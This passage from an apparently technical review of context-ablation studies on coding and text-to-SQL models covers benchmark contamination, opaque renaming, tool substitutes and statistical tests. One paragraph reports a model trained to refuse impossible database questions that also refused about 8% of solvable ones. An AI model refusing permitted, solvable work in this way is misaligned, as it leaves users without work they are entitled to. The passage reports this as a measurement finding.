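The other real films help rule out the possibility that the model knew only the films in this public benchmark. Yang and colleagues matched each film with another from about the same year and with a similar number of IMDb votes, then added the same kinds of errors. DeepSeek repaired almost as many identifiers as it had for the benchmark films, and slightly more years. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented names, because the rows are different and may be easier or harder to repair.

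Not every change should be explained this way. The model removed commas more often after the renaming, even though removing a comma requires no knowledge of films. All 90 repairs with syllable names came from 7 of the 50 groups of rows. The prompt doesn't say that commas are errors, and the model seems to have treated them as errors in some groups but not in others.

A second table, of American hospitals, shows that a model can fail at a task that looks impossible but is solvable. In this table, the letter x replaces some characters in names, addresses and numbers. The syllable version builds its names from 24 syllables that appear in every group of rows, so a solver could in principle restore 95 damaged names with certainty. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other three commercial models restored between 8 and 12. Anyone who tested only those three might have concluded that the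 names were unrecoverable.

Yang and colleagues also tested TabClean, a system that writes cleaning programs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its model. For the columns that name or locate something, they report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and wrong edits. TabClean scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the hospitals whatever the names were. It scored 1.00 throughout on a table of beers, where many errors only require splitting values such as "San Francisco CA" into a city and a state. On the films it scored at most 0.03, even with the real names.

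Access to more rows may explain TabClean's success, so the result doesn't establish that writing a program makes a model less dependent on familiar names. TabClean saw whole tables, in which the same hospital appears many times, so it could copy a correct value from another row. The direct editors saw each hospital only once per prompt. Baran, an older repair system that Yang and colleagues ran without outside knowledge, improved from about 0.3 to over 0.9 on the hospitals when it received the whole table and the location of every error. The film scores also leave out the years, so they don't show whether a program would have chosen the middle year.

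### Missing columns in a database

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) change the correct answer along with the context. They started from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases with reference SQL queries, and altered the schemas in ten ways. When they rename columns, they choose new names with similar meanings and update the reference query to match, so the task stays solvable. When they remove a column that the reference query uses, they replace the query as the correct answer with a fixed sentence saying that there is not enough information.

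Zhang and colleagues rightly leave these impossible tasks out of their accuracy results. If they included them, nearly every answer would count as a failure. Each model's drop would then be about as large as its original score, so the best model would appear to rely most on the missing column.

Renaming had a small effect on the models Zhang and colleagues tested, all long since surpassed. GPT-4's execution accuracy fell from 47% to 45%, and four smaller models trained on the original schemas lost between 2 and 6 points. The two test sets differ slightly because tasks were dropped if their reference query no longer ran, so a 2-point change is weak evidence that renaming had an effect. Still, these drops are much smaller than the 14-point drop in the notebook study, where the names were removed.

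An opaque name can also leave the model able to write the query but unable to choose the right column. When Helwig (2026), in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, replaced informative names in database schemas with opaque ones, a model's execution accuracy on 1,082 questions fell from 92% to 42%. The model could still copy the opaque names into a query, but it had lost much of the evidence about what they meant. The meaning of some columns can be inferred from their values, though not when the values are just "Yes" and "No". In a separate test on a medical database, Helwig's system decoded 95.5% of 134 diagnosis codes from the values alone, because the codes belong to a published standard.

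Counting a refusal as the correct answer, as *EvoSchema* does, works only if models refuse impossible tasks and attempt solvable ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one model, Code Llama, to do this. It gave the expected refusal on about 84% of the impossible tasks but also refused about 8% of the original tasks, all of which were solvable.

How often current models refuse depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and they rarely do so unless it encourages them to. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed database questions, including 200 with part of the necessary schema missing. With no warning, the models detected 32% of all flaws. With a warning that the question might contain errors, they detected 67% of all flaws and 59% of the missing schemas. When told that the question was definitely flawed, they detected 93% of all flaws, but wrote a query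 for only 52% of the original, valid questions. Without a warning, most models asked about a missing column will probably make something up.

### Finding the tasks that are still solvable

The most direct remedy is for people to judge whether each task is solvable under each condition, as they did for 50 notebook tasks. Covering all 1,654 test tasks would take 6,616 decisions, or 33,080 votes with five people voting on each. A random sample needs fewer votes and gives a rough ceiling on performance for each condition, but it doesn't show which of the remaining tasks are solvable. People can also be wrong, especially if they don't have to write the code.

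Before any model runs, a program can check every task by searching for each name and value from the reference line in what remains of the prompt after the ablation. In the smoker task, these are the names `df`, "smoke" and "smoker" and the values "Yes" and "No". If "smoke" appears only in the output table, removing that table makes the task unsolvable. The search has to match whole words, or it will find "smoke" inside "smoker".

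Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, use a rule like this for translation puzzles from linguistics competitions. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, followed by questions. For each example sentence *j*, they calculate

D(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example *j*.

A puzzle counts as partly unsolvable without example *j* if D(*j*) is above zero. Of 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one such example. Yet three leading models often answered correctly when it was removed, and seldom said that information was missing, although they were instructed to. The models may have already known the language, or worked out the missing word from a related form.

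Majmudar and Filatova call the rule an approximation and warn that it fails when a solver's prior knowledge overlaps with the task. For code, this overlap is large, because any experienced programmer knows common names and conventions. The rule can also be too strict. It would flag the smoker task if "No" were missing, although a program that checks only for "Yes" works just as well. It can also be too lenient, because a name can appear in the prompt without making clear what it refers to.

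Another option is to let a strong model attempt the task. For *ContextBench* (2026), developers marked the code needed to fix each of 1,136 problems in real software. They accepted a selection as sufficient if a model that saw only that code could write a fix that passed the tests, typically within five attempts. If the model failed, other developers marked the code again, up to two more times. The work took six researchers and a group of expert developers four months.

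A pass is good evidence that the context is sufficient, unless the model memorized the fix during training. A failure is much weaker evidence that something is missing, as *ContextBench* acknowledges, because the task may be hard even with sufficient context. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will fail five times in a row 17% of the time. With a 10% chance, it will fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

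### Scoring what remains

Once the solvable tasks are known, the experimenter can compare scores on only those that are solvable both with and without the input. A drop on these tasks can't come from missing information, so it shows that the model relied on something it didn't need. Distribution shift may still contribute to the drop, and the comparison uses far less data. If only 34% of the notebook tasks are solvable without the tables, about 560 of the 1,654 remain. These tasks probably have clearer comments or simpler steps, so the result may not hold for the tasks left out.

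Some tasks are unsolvable only because the grader is too strict. If nothing in the prompt gives the name of the column the code must create, "is_smoker" is as good as "smoke", and the grader could compare the values and ignore the name. The full prompt needs the same looser grading, because otherwise part of the change in accuracy will come from the change of grader. Comparing the drops under strict and loose grading shows how much of the loss was due to the name alone.

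Looser grading also produces errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a wrong query can return the same result as the reference by chance, for instance when both return nothing, so they had people grade a sample. The reference can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that, in a table of medical articles, 94% of TabClean's credited repairs reproduced a faulty date conversion in the reference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored a journal's correct serial number but got no credit, because the reference contained "22-Mar" instead.

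It also helps to sort the failures by cause. A program that crashes because it asks for a column that doesn't exist has a different problem from one that runs but calculates the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues attribute the large effect of column names to such crashes, but they don't count them. The crashes are easy to count because pandas reports the missing name.

However, not every wrong name causes a crash. DataCoder wrote "Smoke" instead of "smoke" for the new column, and that mistake alone would not have caused one, because pandas creates a column under whatever name it receives. A better test is to correct the names in the failed program and run it again. If it now passes, the logic was right and the model lacked only the name. This is easy when one wrong name clearly stands for one right name, but when a program uses the wrong column altogether, correcting the name would also correct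 the model's reasoning.

When failures are hard to classify, researchers can ask another model to judge them. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), which tests whether models can build whole programs from scratch, Claude Opus 5 read the specification, test, error message and code for each failure. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 of 744 attempts, for instance because the specification was incomplete or a test was too rigid. If those failures were ignored, 16 of the 29 attempts would have succeeded. But the judge can overlook a requirement that follows from several parts of a long specification, and so attribute the model's mistake to the task. In an ablation, this error would make the task look unsolvable even though the remaining inputs were sufficient and the model failed because it relied on the removed one.

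## Does an unchanged score show that the input was ignored?

When a context ablation leaves the score unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the model ignored the removed input. But the model may have used the input and still managed without it. Suppose a model solves the smoker task equally well when the header of the input table is missing. It may normally read the header and yet lose nothing, for any of four reasons:

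- Another input contains the same information. The comment also includes the word "smoker", so the model can take the name from there.
- The model can guess what is missing. For example, the name of a column that contains "north" and "south" is probably `region`.
- The model remembers it. If the table is a well-known public dataset, the model may have learned its column names in training.
- The removal brings a gain and a loss that cancel. Cutting a long file, for instance, takes away useful facts but also shortens the prompt.

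A small study can also miss a real drop by chance.

### When another input contains the same information

*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of duplicated information. The team trained models to read a bug report and find the file that needs to change. The models ranked up to 100 candidate files by their paths, such as `auth/login.py`. One version also saw up to 50 lines from the top of each file. The test set was SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 issues (bug reports and requests) from public Python projects. In one condition, the team replaced the paths with opaque codes such as `d_f4e8/d_a406/m_008e.py`.

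The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen2.5-14B ranked first a file that the programmers' own fix had changed.

| Paths | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| Opaque | 39.7 | 0.3 |

The code adds 1.3 points with the original paths but 39.3 points with opaque paths, so someone who ran only the first comparison would think the code nearly useless. Removing both the code and the informative paths lowers the score by 56.7 points, three times the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

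The versions with and without code are separately trained models, so this comparison doesn't show what either one relies on. A second test avoids this problem by hiding most of the code from a single, smaller model. Its score fell by 1.0 point with the original paths, but fell sharply with opaque ones.

Deleting one of two duplicates can't reveal which of them the model uses when it has both. Chen, Lao and colleagues tested this by making the path and the code point to different files. They took the issues on which the 14B model had ranked the right file first, and swapped that file's path with the path of another random file, leaving the code in place. In 63% of cases, the model's first choice moved to the file that now had the right path but the wrong code. So this model mostly followed the path and used the code as a fallback. Another model, trained with shuffled paths on half of its examples,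 switched in only 1% of cases. The two models had found the right file about equally often with the original paths.

An agent that can search a repository and open files has many more ways to replace a missing input. On 193 of the issues, GPT-4.1-mini's first choice of file was right 142 times with the original paths and 92 times with opaque ones. gpt-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, was right 188 times with each set of paths. This doesn't show that gpt-6.1-sol ignores paths, because it may use them when they are informative and search the code when they are not.

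Sometimes one input duplicates nearly all the useful information in the others. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches that an agent running GPT-4 wrote for SWE-bench issues. In 32.67% of cases, the issue description already contained the complete solution. On such tasks, removing documentation or similar code from the context can hardly lower the score, even if the agent normally reads them.

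### A tool that acts and informs

Khoeurn and colleagues found a gain and a loss that nearly cancel. Their database agent works through a semantic layer, a vocabulary of business terms that stands between the user and the tables. It has three tools:

- one lists the vocabulary, but not the real names of tables and columns;
- the translator takes a structured query in that vocabulary and compiles it into SQL;
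- the last one runs the agent's final query.

The prompt forbids the agent from looking up names in the database's catalog, so the agent sees the real column names only in the SQL that the translator returns. Removing the translator therefore takes away both a compiler and the agent's only source of those names.

To separate the two losses, Khoeurn and colleagues built a read-only lookup as a substitute for the translator. It gives the agent the same information but doesn't write SQL or run anything. The agent lists the business terms it needs, and the lookup returns the table and the column or formula behind each one.

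Let A be the success rate of the full agent, C the rate without the translator, and S the rate with the lookup in the translator's place. Subtracting S and adding it back gives

A − C = A − S + S − C = (A − S) + (S − C).

This equation holds for any S, even a useless one. It becomes informative when the lookup shows the agent the same things as the translator. A and S then differ only in whether the agent has the compiler, so A − S is the compiler's contribution. S and C differ only in whether the agent can see the real names, so S − C is the view's contribution.

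Khoeurn and colleagues ran 135 tasks on SQLite databases and 197 on BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, all from the benchmark Spider 2.0-Lite. The table gives success rates in percent and differences in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Small mismatches between the rates and differences come from rounding.

| Model and databases | A | S | C | A − C | A − S | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
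| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5 | 64.2 | 51.6 | +7.9 | −4.7 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| **Opaque names** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
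| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 47.4 | 60.7 | 14.8 | +32.6 | −13.3 | +45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 10.4 | 17.8 | 6.2 | +4.2 | −7.4 | +11.6 |

With Gemini on BigQuery, removing the translator lowered success by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This total combines two large, significant effects in opposite directions. Seeing the real names raised success by 24.9 points, and having the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. An ordinary ablation would measure only the total, which would suggest that the translator makes little difference. On SQLite, a non-significant total of 3.2 points likewise combines a gain of 11.6 and a loss of 8.4.

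Replacing the translator with the lookup works better than keeping or removing it, and lets the agent solve 83.1% of the BigQuery tasks. An engineer who saw only the 6.6-point drop might miss this option and keep the translator as a precaution, or remove it to save tokens. The split is just as useful when the drop is large. Qwen3.5-27B lost 35.4 points on BigQuery without the translator, but it also did better with the lookup than with the translator. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings, and the difference was significant in six.

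The translator did harm partly because it can join only tables that are one step apart. In one BigQuery task, the agent had to find which port in a US state lay most often within the reach of tropical storms. This required three tables, and the semantic layer had no path between them. The first call to the translator revealed the hurricane table, the second failed, and the third silently dropped the condition about states. The agent then used its final query to try to read the catalog, so it submitted a list of table names as its answer. When it had the lookup, the agent looked up seven terms at once, got every table and column, and wrote the query itself.

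On BigQuery, Gemini mostly called the translator and then wrote the SQL itself. It built its final query on the translator's SQL in only about 10 of 197 tasks. About one in seven of the translator's predefined BigQuery metrics failed to compile. A better translator could well help, so the negative contribution applies to this tool and not to SQL translators in general.

### How well the substitute matches

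If the lookup had shown the agent more than the translator did, A − S would mix the effects of the compiler and the extra information. To check for this, Khoeurn and colleagues collected everything the agent had seen before its final query and counted the real column names in it. They also calculated what share of the reference query's columns the agent had seen.

With Gemini on SQLite, the agent saw 19.7 column names on average with either tool. These included 90% of the needed columns with the translator and 92% with the lookup. On BigQuery, it saw an average of 13.6 names with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup, which included 92% and 95% of the needed columns, respectively.

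Two conditions can have the same average even when individual tasks differ. In 35 of 411 paired BigQuery runs, Gemini received fewer of the needed columns with the translator, often because a call had failed. The translator lowered success by 16.1 points across all 411 runs and by 13.3 points when those 35 were excluded, so the missing columns do not explain most of the drop.

The count covers only column names. Unlike the lookup, the translator also returns a few rows of data with its SQL. This should favour the translator, which makes its poor result more convincing.

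The translator and the lookup also differ in the number of turns and the format. On SQLite, Gemini made 4.0 tool calls per task and used 40,900 prompt tokens with the translator, compared with 3.4 calls and 24,700 tokens with the lookup. The translator requires a nested query in a strict format, and Gemini sometimes produced a malformed call. Without those failures, the translator's disadvantage on SQLite shrinks from 8.4 points to about 5.3.

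The prompts differ too, because the full agent gets detailed instructions and worked examples for using the translator. When Khoeurn and colleagues reran both conditions with most of this guidance removed, success with the translator fell from 80.0% to 76.0%, while success with the lookup stayed at 88.4%. The guidance had improved success with the translator, so it can't explain the translator's disadvantage. Still, A − S measures the effect of working through this translator, including its format and extra turns, not the effect of compilation alone.

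### Opaque column names

Without the translator, Gemini still solved 76.8% of the SQLite tasks, although none of its inputs contained the real column names. It could often guess them from the business terms. For example, `Album__albumId` refers to a column named `AlbumId`. The databases are also public, so the model may have remembered some names.

To remove both possibilities, Khoeurn and colleagues copied the 30 SQLite databases and gave every table and column an opaque name, such as `c_06e4c`. They did not change the data or the business terms. Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, while its success rate with the translator or the lookup fell by 1.0 point.

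Removing the translator now lowered the score by 56.8 points instead of 3.2, but the translator had not become more useful. The lookup still outscored it by the same 8.4 points. The only change was that the names had become harder to get. Anyone who judged by the ablation alone would keep the wrong part of the tool.

Even 22.2% overstates what the agent could do without seeing the names, because some descriptions in the semantic layer contain sample SQL, and the renaming had put the new names there too. In three runs each, no model solved any of the 24 tasks where the layer showed none of the new names.

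This control blocks guessing and memory at the same time. It can't tell which of them had kept the score at 76.8%.

### When the model remembers what is missing

The film records in the data-repair study showed that a model can supply a missing identifier from memory. When this happens in an ablation, the removed input looks unimportant, even though it would matter on a database the model had never seen.

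Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024). They compared Spider, a public text-to-SQL benchmark from 2018, with Termite, ten new databases that they wrote by hand and encrypted to keep them out of training data. They then removed the sample rows and the links between tables, which state that a column in one table refers to a column in another. A model that has memorized how the tables are linked should not need either. The table shows accuracy in percent.

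| Question difficulty | Spider, full | Spider, reduced | Termite, full | Termite, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 91.1 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that memory plays a crucial role, because accuracy fell more on Termite. The results by question difficulty support this less well. The largest drop, 12 points, is on Termite's easy questions, which involve only one table each, so the missing links between tables can't be the cause. The drop might be due to the missing sample rows or to chance, since 12 points is about six questions. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider.

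Their direct test of memory is more convincing. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample rows, and asked GPT-3.5 to fill in the names. It recovered 33% of them on Spider and 13% on Termite. The Termite figure is a rough estimate of how many names the model can guess without having memorized them. If the names in both sets are about equally easy to guess, the other 20 points on Spider come from memory.

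Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in *SPENCE* by rewording benchmark questions. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the team ranked them by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. If a model has memorized the original wording, its accuracy should fall as the paraphrases get further from it. The team tested six models on four text-to-SQL benchmarks. Accuracy on Spider fell steadily, by more than 10 points for the most distant paraphrases, but it hardly changed on BIRD, which appeared in 2023.

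To summarize the trend, Safarzadeh and colleagues use Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of paraphrase ranks:

τ = (pairs in which the more distant rank scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs.

A value of −1 means that accuracy falls at every step. The average was −0.89 for Spider, −0.76 and −0.71 for two benchmarks from 2019, and −0.35 for BIRD.

Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data, so the pattern is consistent with memorization. But Safarzadeh and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and that older benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and style. One of their examples suggests another cause. When the paraphrase changed "distinct countries" to "unique countries", the model left the SQL keyword `DISTINCT` out of its answer. The paraphrase had removed a hint about which keyword to use, as well as a familiar sentence.

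### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Models can often name the faulty file for a SWE-bench issue without access to the repository. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked for the path of the file to fix. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gave the correct path for 76% of the 500 hand-checked issues in SWE-bench Verified.

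Some issues mention the path, so Liang and colleagues also calculated results for only the issues with no file path or import statement in the text. o3 was right for 70% of these issues in Verified, 50% in a set of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 47% in a set from other popular projects, such as pandas and NumPy. Removing the list of files from o3's context might hardly change its score on SWE-bench, even though the list could be essential in a private project.

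The 47% can't come from memory of the benchmark, so it probably reflects general familiarity with well-known projects and sensible guessing. For example, an issue that names a class often reveals which file to look in. The additional 23 points on Verified are better evidence of memorized tasks. But people selected the Verified issues, and clearer descriptions may explain part of the difference by making the file easier to find.

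In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Experts revealed each Verified issue piece by piece, without any code, and checked whether the model's answers contained task-specific details not yet in the prompt. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

They then disguised the repositories by rewording the issue, consistently renaming the project's own files and symbols, reordering definitions, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered pass@1 by 6.0 to 14.4 points for four models. Of the four changes, renaming lowered the score most.

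A name such as `LedgerSuite` is also misleading, so the drop could come from bad names rather than from the model losing access to memorized information. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. On Verified, that model's score had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise. On the new tasks, it scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

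They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder in themselves. But this conclusion rests on an unchanged score, and the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that a test of this size could easily miss. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

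Counting actions can also reveal reliance on an input when the score barely changes. When DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about disguised repositories, its average score fell only from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions. On one Django issue, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix. It had evidently used the familiar names to navigate the repository, and it made up for their loss by searching.

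Models have also learned the contents of some public tables, which matters for ablations of data values. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid some of the values in a row and asked models to choose the right ones from five options. Models did significantly better than chance on four of eight public datasets, including the passenger list of the Titanic. When they replaced the column names and categories in that list with codes, accuracy dropped substantially.

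Silvestri and colleagues take any significant advantage over random guessing as a sign of contamination. This test seems too loose, because general knowledge also helps. For instance, a model can infer that a passenger with an expensive ticket probably travelled first class. Replacing the names with codes prevents the model from using either that kind of clue or any memory of the table. Their warning about negative results is sound. They found no sign of contamination on a mushroom dataset that has been public for decades, but they don't conclude that the models had never seen it.

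### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for an unchanged score predicts something different under a further test.

| Explanation | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Another input contains the same information | Remove both inputs | The score falls |
| The model remembers the input | Repeat the removal on fresh data with ordinary names | The score falls |
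| The model guesses the input | Repeat the removal on fresh data with opaque names | The score falls with opaque names but not with ordinary ones |
| A gain and a loss cancel | Add a substitute that restores only one function | Two effects with opposite signs |

It makes sense to search the prompt for repeated names first, to find which inputs to remove together. In the smoker task, the column name may appear in the header, the comment and the earlier code, and removing only some of the copies shows little about whether the model relies on the name. If the search finds no obvious candidates, every pair of inputs can be tested. Five inputs form ten pairs, so with the full prompt and the five single removals there are 16 conditions, half the 32 needed to test every combination. Testing pairs will still miss reliance on a name that appears in three inputs.

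Fresh data helps only if the model has not trained on it, but a test set that is fresh for one model may be in its successor's training data. Fresh tasks can also be harder than old ones, as the 17.27% shows, so a fair comparison uses the drops in score on the two sets rather than the scores themselves.

Opaque names have a different drawback. They replace names the model could have guessed with names nobody could guess, so the drop in score shows that guessing had been possible, not that the model had been reading the header. The same caution applies to the fall from 76.8% to 22.2% in the translator study.

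A substitute is most useful when the removed input comes from a tool that does more than supply that input. Khoeurn and colleagues suggest web-page readers and the file viewers of coding agents as the next candidates. For a file viewer, the experimenter could paste into the prompt the passages that the agent would have opened, then count how many of the needed lines the agent saw in each condition. The extra condition need not be expensive. On BigQuery, all the Gemini runs cost about $51 in database charges, not counting the model itself.

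When a model could have guessed what an input says, changing the input is a better test of whether the model reads it than removing it. In the smoker task, the experimenter could rename the column to `smoker_status` in the data file and the table header but leave the comment unchanged. A model that writes `df["smoker_status"]` must have read the header, because the name appears nowhere else in the prompt. A model that writes `df["smoker"]` took the name from the comment or from memory, and its program will crash.

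## How much context coding agents need, and how large a study must be to tell

A coding agent is harder to ablate than a model that answers a single prompt. The agent can often look up what the experimenter removed, so the removal may have only a small effect on its score. Detecting a small effect requires a large study, and agents are slow and expensive to run.

*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) compared two selections of code snippets, first on a model without file access and then on an agent with it. For each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, both selections contained 12 snippets from the repository. The first took at most one snippet per file and covered about 12 files, while the second allowed several per file and covered about five. When gpt-5.6-sol had to write the fix in a single reply without tools, it solved 39.2% of the issues with the first selection and 46.8%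 with the second. An agent running Sonnet 5, which could open any file but not search, solved 65.9% with the first and 64.5% with the second, so the second selection's 7.6-point advantage disappeared.

Access to the files is the most likely reason, but the model changed too, so the comparison can't prove it. An earlier version of the agent test had shown an advantage of 18.2 points. Adkins and Trapaidze withdrew that result when they checked which model had produced each transcript and found that a launch script had run Opus 4.8 in one condition and Sonnet 5 in the other.

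### Instruction files

Many repositories now contain an instruction file for agents, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which typically describes the code's layout, the build and test commands, and the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Its 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four models attempted each task once with no file, once with a file the model had generated itself, and once with the developers' file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and, in brackets, the average cost per task.

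| Model | No file | Model's own file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 ($1.15) | 65.2 ($1.33) | 70.3 ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 ($0.38) | 68.1 ($0.57) | 68.1 ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 ($0.18) | 50.7 ($0.20) | 55.8 ($0.19) |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 ($0.13) | 47.1 ($0.15) | 53.6 ($0.15) |
| Average | 59.6 ($0.46) | 57.8 ($0.56) | 62.0 ($0.55) |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and the models' own files lowered it by 1.8 (p = 0.37). On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, the models' own files lowered it by about half a point (p = 0.87). The only significant difference in success was the 4.2-point advantage of the developers' files over the models' own (p = 0.038). The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks, because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 14% of the time by chance.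 The rise in cost, about 20%, is much better established.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the files the models wrote mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. To check, they deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran the tests, leaving out Sonnet 4.5. The models' files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This fits their suspicion, but they report no significance test for the gain, which is about as small as the one that could have been due to chance.

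Even a clear gain would not show that the content of a file matters. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected. An irrelevant file of the same length, like the one Yang and Fan used, would be a useful control.

Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* is a smaller study with more repetition. It took tasks from code changes that three Python projects had accepted, and judged each attempt with the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. Depending on the condition, the agent had no instruction file, the full file in its prompt, or a folder of files and a hint to consult them when needed. Each agent tried each task three times in each of the three conditions, for 288 evaluated attempts in all. The table shows the percentage that passed.

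| Agent | No file | Full file | Files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3 (24 of 45) | 55.6 (25 of 45) | 55.6 (25 of 45) |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8 (30 of 51) | 56.9 (29 of 51) | 52.9 (27 of 51) |

For two of the projects, the on-demand files contained about 10 and 18 times as many words as the instruction file, so the last column tests a different text as well as a different delivery method.

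Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one task, the program had to renew a login token in advance, but the agent's code only retried after a failure. When Khatri ran two such tasks 36 more times, Codex failed every time. Claude Code passed the token task in two of three attempts without a file, one with the full file and none with the on-demand files. Khatri's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few tasks and one person's reading of the failures.

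### The code around an edit

In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from looking things up. He gave it the files that the reference fix changes, so it did not have to find them, and varied how much of their contents it saw. The 70 tasks were all the SWE-bench Verified issues whose reference fix changes more than one file, except one whose reference fix failed its own tests.

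| Context | Solved | Average tokens of context | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Code to be edited, outlines of the rest | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Code to be edited, nothing of the rest | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The outlines listed classes and function signatures without the code inside them. Both shorter versions kept the code that was outside functions and classes, such as imports. Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden predicted that outlines would do better than nothing, and he reports that the prediction failed.

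Shortening a file can make a task impossible, because the model has to copy exactly the lines it wants to replace. Before running the model, Sam-Bodden therefore used a program to check every change in every reference fix, confirming that the lines to be deleted, or the line beside an insertion, appeared verbatim in the context. All 70 tasks passed this check in all three conditions, so no condition lost tasks because the context lacked lines the model had to copy for the reference fix. The check doesn't establish that the model could work out what to write. For example, a function elsewhere in the file might return a value in an unusual format, which an outline would not show.

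The comparison with whole files is harder to interpret because the shorter versions show in full only the code that needs to change, which also reveals where to make the edit. This hint may partly explain why 25 tasks were solved without the rest of the file, compared with 19 with it.

The model had a single attempt, apart from up to two chances to correct edits that did not apply, and it could not run any code. Context seems likely to have a larger effect in this setting than for an agent working in several steps, which could recover by reading more. Sam-Bodden argues from the same ability to recover that this setting is the least likely to reveal effects of context, but the results of Adkins and Trapaidze fit the pattern of a larger effect when the agent can't recover. His study is therefore a reasonable place to look for an effect, but it provides little evidence about agents that can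 open files and test their own fixes.

### McNemar's test

The model solved two fewer tasks with outlines than with none of the remaining context. McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a difference could be chance when both conditions use the same tasks. It ignores tasks with the same outcome in both conditions, which leaves ten here. The model solved four of these only with outlines and six only without them.

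If the outlines make no difference, each of these ten tasks is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 10 tosses is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 2¹⁰ = 386 / 1,024 = 0.377.

The numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads. A 6-to-4 split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so we double the result and get p = 0.754. If outlines had no effect, about three out of four such studies would still show a difference at least this large.

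The same calculation gives p = 0.07 for whole files against nothing of the rest, where the split was 1 to 7. When two conditions disagree on ten tasks, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 gives a p-value below 0.05. With fewer disagreements, the smallest sufficient split is 6 to 0, so no difference of less than 8.6 points could have been significant in a study of this size.

A large effect needs far fewer tasks. In another test, Sam-Bodden gave Sonnet 4.6 a set of 45 questions about the behaviour of 15 classes, taken from the classes' own tests. The model answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a short plain-language summary. It answered 23 questions correctly only from the code and none only from the summary, a split that chance would produce less than once in a million times. It made no difference whether Sonnet 4.6 or a model with 3 billion parameters had written the summary.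 So 45 questions were enough to show that a summary can't replace the code, even though 70 tasks were too few to settle whether outlines help.

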